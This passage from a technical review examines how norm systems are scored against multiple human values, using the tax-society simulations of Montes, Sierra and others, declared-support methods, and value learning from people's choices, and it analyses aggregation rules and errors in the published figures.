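The two routes can also give different results when some people don't hold all the values. Suppose α scores security 1 and privacy 0, while β scores security 1 and has no view on privacy. Averaging over values first gives (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, while averaging over people first gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Sierra and colleagues expect individuals to adopt and rank their own values, so such differences would be common.

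### The product rule for equality and fairness

In the tax society, an outside examiner supplies all the scores, so only the values need combining. Montes and Sierra want the joint score to be high only when the norms promote equality and fairness together. They multiply the two state scores, and change the sign of the product when both are negative, so that two failures do not count as a success:

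F(s) = −f_eq(s) × f_fair(s) if both scores are negative

F(s) = f_eq(s) × f_fair(s) otherwise

The rule works as intended when both scores are positive, but when one is negative, an improvement can lower the joint score. For example, if equality scores −1, the joint score depends on fairness as follows.

| Fairness | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

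Raising fairness from 0 to 0.5 lowers the joint score from 0 to −0.5, and perfect fairness gets the same joint score as the worst unfairness. Whenever equality is negative, the joint score is highest when fairness is closest to zero. The same is true of equality when fairness is negative.

This problem affects the published results. In the tax society where nothing changes, equality is 0.34, fairness is −0.59, and Montes and Sierra report a joint score of −0.22. Their best norms for equality improve both values, raising equality to 0.95 and fairness to −0.28, but the joint score falls to −0.26. A search that starts among norms with negative fairness scores could therefore move towards lower equality until it finds norms that make fairness positive.

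One way to fix this is to rescale both scores to between 0 and 1 before multiplying them. The joint score is then 2√(ab) − 1, where a = (1 + f_eq)/2 and b = (1 + f_fair)/2. It also lies between −1 and 1, and it never falls when either score rises. Applied to the average scores, it gives −0.26 for the unchanged society and 0.18 for the best norms for equality. A score of −1 on either value still makes the joint score −1, whatever the other score is.

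### Combining before or after averaging over paths

The designer also has to choose when to combine the scores. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three options: at each step, once for each path, or after averaging over the paths. The best course of action is the same under all three if the scores are combined with a weighted sum, but it may differ if they are combined with a non-linear rule, such as a product or a minimum.

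Sierra and colleagues combine scores at each step, because their aggregation functions apply to the preference for one state over another. This can undo the benefit of starting from state scores. Suppose a norm makes a platform alternate between two states. One step raises security by 0.5 and lowers privacy by 0.5, and the next step does the reverse. Each value's gains add up to zero over the cycle, but the minimum of the two gains is −0.5 at every step, so aggregating by the minimum gives the norm an alignment of −0.5 for as long as it runs. The designer can avoid this by combining the values into one score for each state and then measuring the gains in that score.

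Montes and Sierra's joint score combines the values at the final state of each path. The next table compares this with combining the averages, for three norms that each lead to the listed outcomes with equal probability.

| Norm | Scores for the two values | Average of products | Product of averages | Average of minimums | Minimum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
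| One or the other | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Steady | always (0.6, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The steady norm has the highest average for both values, but the average of products ranks it below the norm that achieves both values or neither. The reason is a standard identity for two random quantities X and Y:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is positive if the two values tend to be high on the same paths. Multiplying before averaging therefore gives higher scores to norms that tend to promote both values on the same paths, even when this makes it more likely that neither value is promoted.

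Montes and Sierra's best norms for the joint score have an equality score of 0.71 and a fairness score of 0.88. The product of these averages is 0.62, but the joint score is 0.66. If all three figures come from the same paths, and the two values are never both negative, the gap of about 0.04 is the covariance between equality and fairness across paths.

A covariance that large would be surprising. If each evader ends up in the poorest group independently of the others, fairness has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the equality score would need a standard deviation of at least 0.23 across paths, about seven times its spread at the start of the simulation. Some of the gap may come from sampling error and from the search tending to pick estimates that are favorable by chance.

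Other published figures for the joint score are also slightly inconsistent. In the unchanged society, the evaders are spread at random through the population, so the covariance is zero and the joint score should be about −0.20, not the published −0.22. The Shapley values for the joint score add up to 0.83, but they should equal the reported gain of 0.88. Small differences between joint scores are therefore not very informative.

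Mertens and colleagues illustrate the choice with a patient and a company. The patient goes through a treatment once and needs that one outcome to be good as a whole, so it makes sense to combine the scores for each path before averaging. The company processes many videos every day and cares about average speed and power consumption, so it can combine the averages. A tax code is like the treatment because a society lives through only one path. An operator that applies the same norm to thousands of separate small groups is closer to the company, though the members of each group still experience only one path.

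Sometimes more than one timescale matters. In Mertens and colleagues' main example, an employer assigns three workers to tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A single large dose can injure a worker at once, while smaller doses can add up to harm over a month or over years. A responsible employer has to limit exposure on all these timescales, and Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods, which each deal with one timescale, are not enough.

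### Protecting the value that does worse

Montes and Sierra also propose a measure that combines the values after averaging. They call a set of values compatible to degree d under a norm system if the system's alignment with every value in the set is at least d. The highest such d is the lowest of the alignments:

d_max = min over v in V of Algn(N, v)

For example, equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.60 under the best norms for fairness, but only to degree −0.28 under the best norms for equality. Montes and Sierra then search for the norm system with the highest d_max.

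| Norm system | Equality | Fairness | Joint score | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.59 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Best for the joint score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Best for compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The best norms for compatibility score 0.03 higher on equality and 0.14 lower on fairness than the best norms for the joint score. Montes and Sierra concede that one could argue these results are "not much of an improvement" over the search for the joint score. A designer would need a strong reason to protect the lower score before preferring these norms.

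The norms that maximise compatibility also have the highest catch and fine rates, at 45% and 85%, compared with 31% and 77% under the best norms for the joint score. Yet fewer evaders end up in the poorest group, an average of 8.7 out of ten instead of 9.4. Society also splits into two groups under these norms, one above and one below a wealth of 50, with the evaders in the lower group.

Maximising compatibility is different from maximising the average, across paths, of the lower of the two state scores. Montes and Sierra point out that the order of taking the minimum and the expectation matters. In the example of the norm that achieves one value or the other, the minimum of the averages is 0.5, but the minimum on every path is 0. Two values can therefore be highly compatible by this definition even if no single path serves both.

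Montes and Sierra also ask whether a joint score preserves compatibility, meaning that the score is at least d whenever every value's alignment is at least d. A weighted average always does, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest score. The product usually doesn't, because the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is no higher than either. Under the best norms for the joint score, the values are compatible to degree 0.71, but the joint score is 0.66.

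The search for compatibility uses only each system's lowest alignment score, so a system with scores of 0.74 and 0.74 ties with one that has 0.74 and 0.90, although the second is better. The designer can break such ties by comparing the next-lowest scores.

### Five values and a vote

Riad and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for the joint score. Their 2023 study adapts the tax society so that the government and four of the five wealth groups each hold one value:

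- **Government:** equality of wealth.
- **Poorest group:** a low tax rate for itself.
- **Second-poorest group:** no value, to show how other people's values affect it.
- **Middle group:** fairness, meaning that evaders end up in the poorest group.
- **Second-richest group:** a large net gain from the common fund.
- **Richest group:** a large share of the society's total wealth.

The method treats each value as a separate objective and looks for all the Pareto optimal norm systems, which form the Pareto front. The values don't need a common scale, because the method compares norm systems separately on each value, such as equality or fairness.

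Riad and colleagues ran four evolutionary algorithms, which are related to the genetic algorithm that Montes and Sierra used, 30 times each. They tested one version with only equality and fairness and another with all five values. They compared the algorithms by how much of the space of possible scores their solutions covered, where more is better. With two values, NSGA-II had the highest average at 0.90, while MOMBI2 averaged 0.03. With five values, MOEA/DD had the highest at 0.39, followed by MOMBI2 at 0.38. An algorithm that does well with two values may therefore be a poor choice for five.

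A Pareto front can contain many norm systems, so the government asks the 200 citizens to vote. Each citizen picks one of the norms' parameters at random, such as their own group's share of the fund, and votes for the system in which that parameter is highest. The system with the most votes wins.

This vote does not combine the citizens' values, because a citizen's choice of parameter is unrelated to the value their group holds. If the voting rule is taken literally, a citizen who gives priority to the tax rate votes for the system that taxes their own group the most. In the winning system for five values, the poorest group pays 71%, the highest rate of any group, although that group values only a low tax rate. A simple improvement would have been to ask citizens to vote for the system that scores highest on their own value.

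With two values, the winning system scored 0.80 for fairness and 0.86 for equality. The single-value norms from 2021 scored higher on the value they were designed for but balanced the two less well. Riad and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method did better, even while serving both values at once. They also list a fairness score of 0 for the best norms for equality, where Montes and Sierra reported −0.28.

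The fairer comparison is with the norms from 2022 that serve both values, and the new system beats the most compatible of those on both scores. However, its printed parameters break the model's rules. The groups' shares of the fund add up to 276% instead of 100%, and the government catches evaders 92% of the time, though the limit is 50%. The program may have rescaled these numbers, but the study doesn't mention this. Without rescaling, the government had far more money and much better detection than in the original society, and the two sets of results are not comparable.

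### A shared scale

In the winning system for five values, the richest group scores 0.24 and the poorest scores 0.29. Although these scores are similar, 0.24 is close to the worst possible result for the richest group, because the richest fifth of a population always owns at least a fifth of the wealth and so cannot score below 0.20. The second-richest group scores 1.05, which is outside the range from −1 to 1.

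Any rule that combines several scores into one assumes that they share a scale in some respect, which depends on the rule. An average requires the same units, so that a rise of 0.1 in equality counts as much as a rise of 0.1 in fairness. A minimum requires comparable levels, so that it makes sense to say that one value is promoted less than another. With a product, doubling all the scores for one value leaves the ranking unchanged, but moving that value's zero point can change it.

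Montes and Sierra limit all state scores to the range from −1 to 1 to make values easier to compare. This keeps any value from dominating because its numbers are larger, but the same score can still mean different things for different values. Under the most compatible norms, equality and fairness both score 0.74. Equality rose from 0.34, which is 61% of its possible improvement, while fairness rose from −0.59, which is 84%. Whether the norms treat the two values equally depends on whether the final score or the share of possible improvement matters.

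Comparing different people's scores raises the same difficulty. Suppose α scores a norm 0.5 and β scores it −0.2, so the average is 0.15. If β only uses scores between −0.2 and 0.2, the designer could stretch them to the full range from −1 to 1. β's score would then be −1 and the average −0.25. Rescaling is right if β is merely cautious with numbers, but wrong if β cares less than α. The designer can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

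Sierra and colleagues accept part of this assumption. They grant that judging values by outcomes requires the values to be commensurable, but not that it requires a particular aggregation function. They add that even for a single system, there may be different variables to observe and different ways to score them. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of one value is worth how much of another. It also covers only comparisons between values, and a person who can weigh privacy against security may still have no way to compare their own loss of privacy with someone else's.

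They leave the choice of rule to future work and suggest looking for the function that gives the highest alignment. That criterion would favor rules that inflate the result. Taking the highest score in the table always gives at least as high an alignment as taking the average, and a rule that always returned 1 would beat both. A good rule needs some other justification, such as the consent of the people whose scores it combines. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) recommends transparent methods from social choice theory, so that people can see how much weight their values receive, but still calls resolving conflicts between values a significant challenge.

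A designer can often choose norms without deciding exactly how much one value matters relative to another. Suppose the joint score is a weighted average of equality and fairness, and the choice is between the four norm systems that Montes and Sierra found. The best norms for fairness score highest if equality has a weight below about 31%. The system found with the product rule scores highest between 31% and 82%, and the most compatible norms do so only between 82% and 83%. The best norms for equality score highest above about 83%. People who disagree widely about the relative importance of equality and fairness could therefore still agree on the same taxes.

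## Other ways to score a norm against a value

Every alignment score so far depends on a model of what happens under the norm. A simpler method is to state directly how far the norm supports the value.

### Declaring what a norm supports

The 2018 work on airport border control took this approach, with the designer rating each norm. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start from ratings of actions instead and calculate the norm's support from them. For each value and each action a, someone supplies two numbers between −1 and 1. One, do(a), is how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the other, skip(a), is how praiseworthy it is not to. They cannot both be positive or both be negative. A norm obliges, permits or prohibits an action in given circumstances, and its support for the value is

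Obligation: (do(a) − skip(a)) / 2

Permission: ε × (do(a) − skip(a)) / 2

Prohibition: −(do(a) − skip(a)) / 2

The designer chooses ε, a number between 0 and 1 for how much permitting an action counts compared with obliging it.

In their example, people find garbage in their way. For civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and skipping it scores 0, because the garbage isn't theirs. For timeliness, cleaning it up scores −0.5 and skipping it scores 0.5. An obligation to clean up therefore supports civility by 0.4 and timeliness by −0.5. Civility is more important, so its weight is 2 and timeliness's is 1, and the norm's total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all the garbage in sight scores 0, and permission to kick garbage aside scores −1 if ε is 1. An optimisation program then picks the set of norms with the highest total, excluding sets in which norms conflict or make each other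 redundant.

This method needs no states, paths or predictions of behaviour, so it can score norms whose effects nobody knows how to simulate. But an obligation to clean up gets the same score whether everyone already cleans up or nobody would obey. Permission to kick garbage aside scores −1 even if people could already do so. Under the 2019 measure, such a permission doesn't change the paths, so its alignment relative to having no norm is zero.

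Adding up the norms' scores also leaves out how the norms work together. In the tax society, evaders stay poor only when detection, the fine and the uneven shares of the fund are combined. A sum of declared scores would give each one the same score whether or not the others were in force.

Serramia and colleagues apply their method to the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey of public opinion. They consider two values, religion and permissiveness, and ask whether a country should permit adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce. The weight of religion is the share of respondents who call it important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness is the remaining share. They score each action against religion using the religious respondents' average opinion of it, and against permissiveness using the other respondents' average opinion.

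| | Weight of religion | Religion on adoption | Permissiveness on adoption | Permit adoption | Permit divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Albania | 0.72 | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.62 | −0.29 |

The method recommends permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. However, the two values don't affect the result, because each score adds the religious respondents' average to the others' average, each weighted by the group's share of the sample, and this sum is the average opinion of all respondents. Dividing the respondents by height would have led to the same recommendations. This also explains why divorce in Albania has, surprisingly, a negative score for permissiveness (−0.18).

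### Outcomes and duties

Serramia and colleagues complain that other researchers often use functions for how norms promote values without defining them mathematically, and they name the 2019 measure as an exception. They describe it as the increase in preference over the transitions that the norm affects, but it averages over every transition on the permitted paths, including those that the norm does not affect.

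Montes and Sierra are more critical of declared support. They object that it lacks justification, and that whether a norm promotes a value has to be judged by outcomes. The 2023 method only partly meets this objection. A critic can now dispute the 0.8 for cleaning up garbage, but the method offers no evidence to settle the dispute. If people avoided an obligation to clean up by taking other streets, the garbage would stay where it is. A trial or a good simulation could reveal this, but the declared score for civility would still be 0.4.

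Defenders of declared support can reply that measuring outcomes leaves out what people owe each other regardless of the results. If a norm lets officials lie to applicants whenever the lie changes nothing for anyone, a declared score can still reflect that the lie itself is blameworthy, while the 2019 measure can reflect this only if the state description includes the lie.

Sileno and Zurek add that judging conduct directly has a practical advantage. An observer can tell at once whether someone has performed a prescribed action, but the consequences may come later and be hard to trace to their cause.

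Declared support still doesn't make duties binding, because it adds up the scores for all values. A large enough gain in timeliness could outweigh any lie, and Serramia and colleagues call their own approach "inherently utilitarian". A designer who wants binding duties can use Sileno and Zurek's idea of constraints to reject every norm system that permits officials to lie, then compare the alignment of the rest. Montes and Sierra's objection is right for a value like equality, which describes how society turns out, but it is much weaker for honesty, which concerns the conduct itself.

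### Learning the scores from people's choices

A program can also infer scores from comparisons and choices, so that no designer has to invent them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that a path's alignment with a value is the sum of the scores of its steps:

A(p) = Σ_d R(s_{d−1}, a_d)

Here R is the score for taking action a_d in state s_{d−1}. Unlike Prf, R depends on the action, so two actions that lead to the same state can have different scores. R can therefore represent values that concern conduct, such as professionalism in the test case involving firefighters, where it means following good practice.

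If all paths have the same length, dividing each sum by that length and averaging over the paths gives the 2019 formula with R in place of Prf. If the lengths vary, the sum and the average per step can disagree. Suppose one route has ten road segments that score −1 each for travel time, and another has twelve that score −0.9 each. The first route has the better sum, −10 against −10.8, but the worse average. A traveller who wants to arrive early should use the sum.

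The assumption excludes anyone who judges a trip by its worst segment. Such a person is indifferent between two bad segments and a bad one followed by a good one, so good and bad segments would need the same score. But they also prefer two good segments to two bad ones, so the scores would have to differ.

To learn R, the program needs comparisons between pairs of paths. Each comparison includes a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better path p serves the value than path p′, with 0.5 for a tie:

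y = exp(A(p)) / (exp(A(p)) + exp(A(p′)))

Solving for the difference gives A(p) − A(p′) = ln(y / (1 − y)), so y = 0.73 means p scores about 1 higher than p′. The comparisons contain only differences, so they determine the paths' scores only up to an additive constant. Without further assumptions, the learned scores therefore show which norm serves a value better, but not whether either norm promotes it.

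The method does not represent norms explicitly, but the transitions can include their effects, for example when breaking a rule sometimes leads to punishment. A designer could therefore learn R from people and use it to score the simulated paths under each norm.

The researchers tested the method in two simulated worlds. In the firefighter case, the program learned from 10,000 comparisons and ranked about 99% of new pairs of paths correctly. In a road network from Shanghai with 714 segments, it learned from 7,000 comparisons and ranked every pair correctly. But the researchers generated all the comparisons from known scores that add up along each path, so the tests show that the program can recover scores of this kind but don't show whether people's values work this way.

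The program also inferred how much weight each driver gives to sustainability, comfort and efficiency from the routes the driver chose. For one simulated driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It assigned some of the weight on efficiency to sustainability because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. The inferred weights explained the driver's routes as well as the true weights did, but they could mislead someone choosing a norm. A speed limit that saved fuel but made trips slower would look better aligned with this driver's values than it was.

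*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* uses real choices by 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The researchers defined the values themselves, counting a faster trip as more time-efficient, a cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and one with fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. A single set of weights for all travellers matched 80.7% of their choices on average, but it gave comfort almost all the weight.

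The researchers suggest a possible reason. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, and they didn't specify which was more comfortable. The program was free to give these routes whatever comfort scores best predicted the choices. Its measure of comfort may therefore partly reflect what travellers like in general, and like the tax society's proxies, it can score well without capturing the value.

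Dividing the travellers into three groups raised the match to 84.5%. About 262 travellers gave priority to comfort, 88 mainly to time and 38 to cost. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that favoured time, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Learned scores can reveal groups with different priorities that nobody has declared. But the group that favoured low cost had incomes about 9% below average, so some of its members may have chosen cheap trains because they could not afford others, and their choices alone don't show whether they did.

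*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this grouping to sequences of decisions. In its method, people say only which of two paths serves a value better, or that the two tie, not by how much. The paper defines alignment as a ranking of paths and uses numbers only to represent that ranking.

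### If value judgements only rank some states

Even a ranking with ties has to compare every pair. Sileno and Zurek point out that value judgements may yield only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. They don't develop the idea, and their own formal sketch still assigns a real number to each action. But the possibility matters for the alignment measure, which averages numbers. The table shows which of the measure's results would remain if a value only ranked some states above others.

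| Result | With a partial ranking of states |
|---|---|
| Size of an alignment or relative alignment | Lost |
| Sign of an alignment | Remains if every path ends at or above its starting state, or every path ends at or below it |
| Order of two norms | Remains in some cases |
| A floor on every path | Remains if the floor is a particular state |
| Joint score for several values | Lost |

Even when the ranking of states is complete, which norm has the higher average can depend on the scores chosen for the states. Suppose one norm always leads to a middling state, while another leads to the best or the worst state with equal probability. If the best state scores 1 and the worst 0, the second norm averages 0.5. The first norm's average is higher if the middling state scores 0.6 and lower if it scores 0.4, though both scores fit the same ranking.

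Scoring every improvement as +1 and every decline as −1 would not solve the problem, because the cycle of wealth from 10 to 20 to 30 and back to 10 would score +1/3 per step. Scoring unranked pairs as 0 would also be misleading, since 0 already stands for a tie.

Some comparisons of norms hold for every state score that respects the ranking. A set of states is upward closed if it contains every state that ranks above any of its members. With finitely many states, norm n1 has at least as high an expected final score as n2 under every score that respects the ranking exactly when n1 is at least as likely as n2 to end in each upward-closed set. The condition is necessary because a score of 1 inside an upward-closed set and 0 outside it respects the ranking. It is sufficient because every score that respects the ranking is a constant plus a weighted sum of these 0-or-1 scores, with positive weights.

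The incremental tax passes this test against no tax in the prisoner's dilemma, if the players start with equal wealth and make the same moves under both. Suppose a designer can't decide whether equality concerns the relative or the absolute gap between the players, and so ranks one state above another only if it is at least as equal by both standards and more equal by one. Whatever the players do, the incremental tax never leaves a larger relative gap than no tax, and it reduces the absolute gap from 9 to 4 for each round by which one player's lone defections outnumber the other's. This ranking keeps the two norms in the same order as Equation 7, though the tax's lead of 0.0026 under that equation has no meaning here. If the designer also required that nobody become poorer, most outcomes under the tax could no longer be ranked against those under no tax.

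The same reasoning applies when each value has its own numerical scale but there is no common scale. Montes and Sierra's four best norm systems would still count as improvements, because each beats the unchanged society in both equality and fairness. Among the four, however, more equality always comes with less fairness, so the designer could not rank any of them above another. Their compatibility scores, which rely on a minimum, would also become meaningless.

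### Breaking a value into properties

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, are less worried about partial orders. They let people use them to rank the importance of values and write that such rankings "can easily be translated into numeric values". But the choice of numbers can decide the result. In the garbage example, civility ranks above timeliness, and Serramia and colleagues turn this into weights of 2 and 1. Weights of 1.2 and 1 fit the ranking equally well, but with them the obligation to clean up scores −0.02 instead of 0.3, and the other two norms also score below zero.

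Osman and d'Inverno mainly contribute a way to specify what a value means. Equation 5 of the 2019 proposal, which Osman co-authored, relies on a set of relevant properties without a method for finding them. Their 2024 model represents each value as a network running from an abstract idea to properties a program can check. Stakeholders agree on the ideas and their importance, and engineers write the properties.

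Their example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a group of single parents, fairness meant that members should give as well as take. In another community, volunteers helped older people, most of whom did not volunteer themselves, so fairness meant sharing the work equally among the volunteers. The network contains both meanings, and each community assigns its own importance to each. A property can describe an action, such as whether someone lied, as well as an outcome.

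The alignment of a norm system, or of anything else whose behaviour a program can check, is

A = Σ_φ I(φ) × sd(φ) / n

Here I(φ) is the importance of property φ, sd(φ) is how well the norm system satisfies it, and n is the number of properties. In the example, give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while the equal division of work has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. This score measures the level of alignment rather than a change in it, because the formula doesn't refer to an earlier state.

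Dividing by the number of properties has two odd effects. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, and adding a third property with an importance of zero would lower the score in the example from 0.475 to 0.32. Dividing by the sum of the importances would solve both problems as long as no importance is negative, and the example would then score 0.63.

The property for give and take also contains a mistake. It increases with the number of requests for help per offer, so a member who asks five times and offers ten times has a satisfaction of −0.5, while one who asks more often than they offer has a positive satisfaction. The single parents wanted the opposite. Anyone who reads the formula can find the mistake and correct it by inverting the ratio, but it would be much harder to find in a single declared number or in the weights of a neural network.

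### When norms and values change each other

All these methods treat the value as fixed while they score the norm. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that an organisation may revise its norms to fit its members' values, and that members may also reconsider their values after living under the norms. If only the norms change, the organisation may keep adapting them to passing demands, and it may need increasingly rigid or complicated rules if it also faces lasting conflicts.

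Ajmeri and colleagues describe two tipping points. At the first, a shift in values forces a change of norms, for example when members lose confidence that the organisation can protect their security and stop following its rules. At the second, members adopt a norm so fully that it permanently changes their values. The proposal sets out a research programme, with no experiment and no formula for either threshold. The metrics they say are missing include one for how far norms promote or demote values. The 2019 measure does this, but only for values that stay the same.

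Suppose a platform introduces identity checks, which have an alignment of +0.4 with security and −0.6 with privacy. At first, members give the two values equal weight, so the overall score is −0.1. After a year with the checks, they care more about security and give it a weight of 0.7. If the alignments are unchanged, the score is now 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.1. The checks are therefore misaligned with members' original values but aligned with their current ones.

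Neither score is wrong, but a designer who used only the later one would favour norms that change people's values until they approve of the norms. Reporting the score under both the old and new weights would show how much of the improvement came from the change in values, which in this example is all of it.
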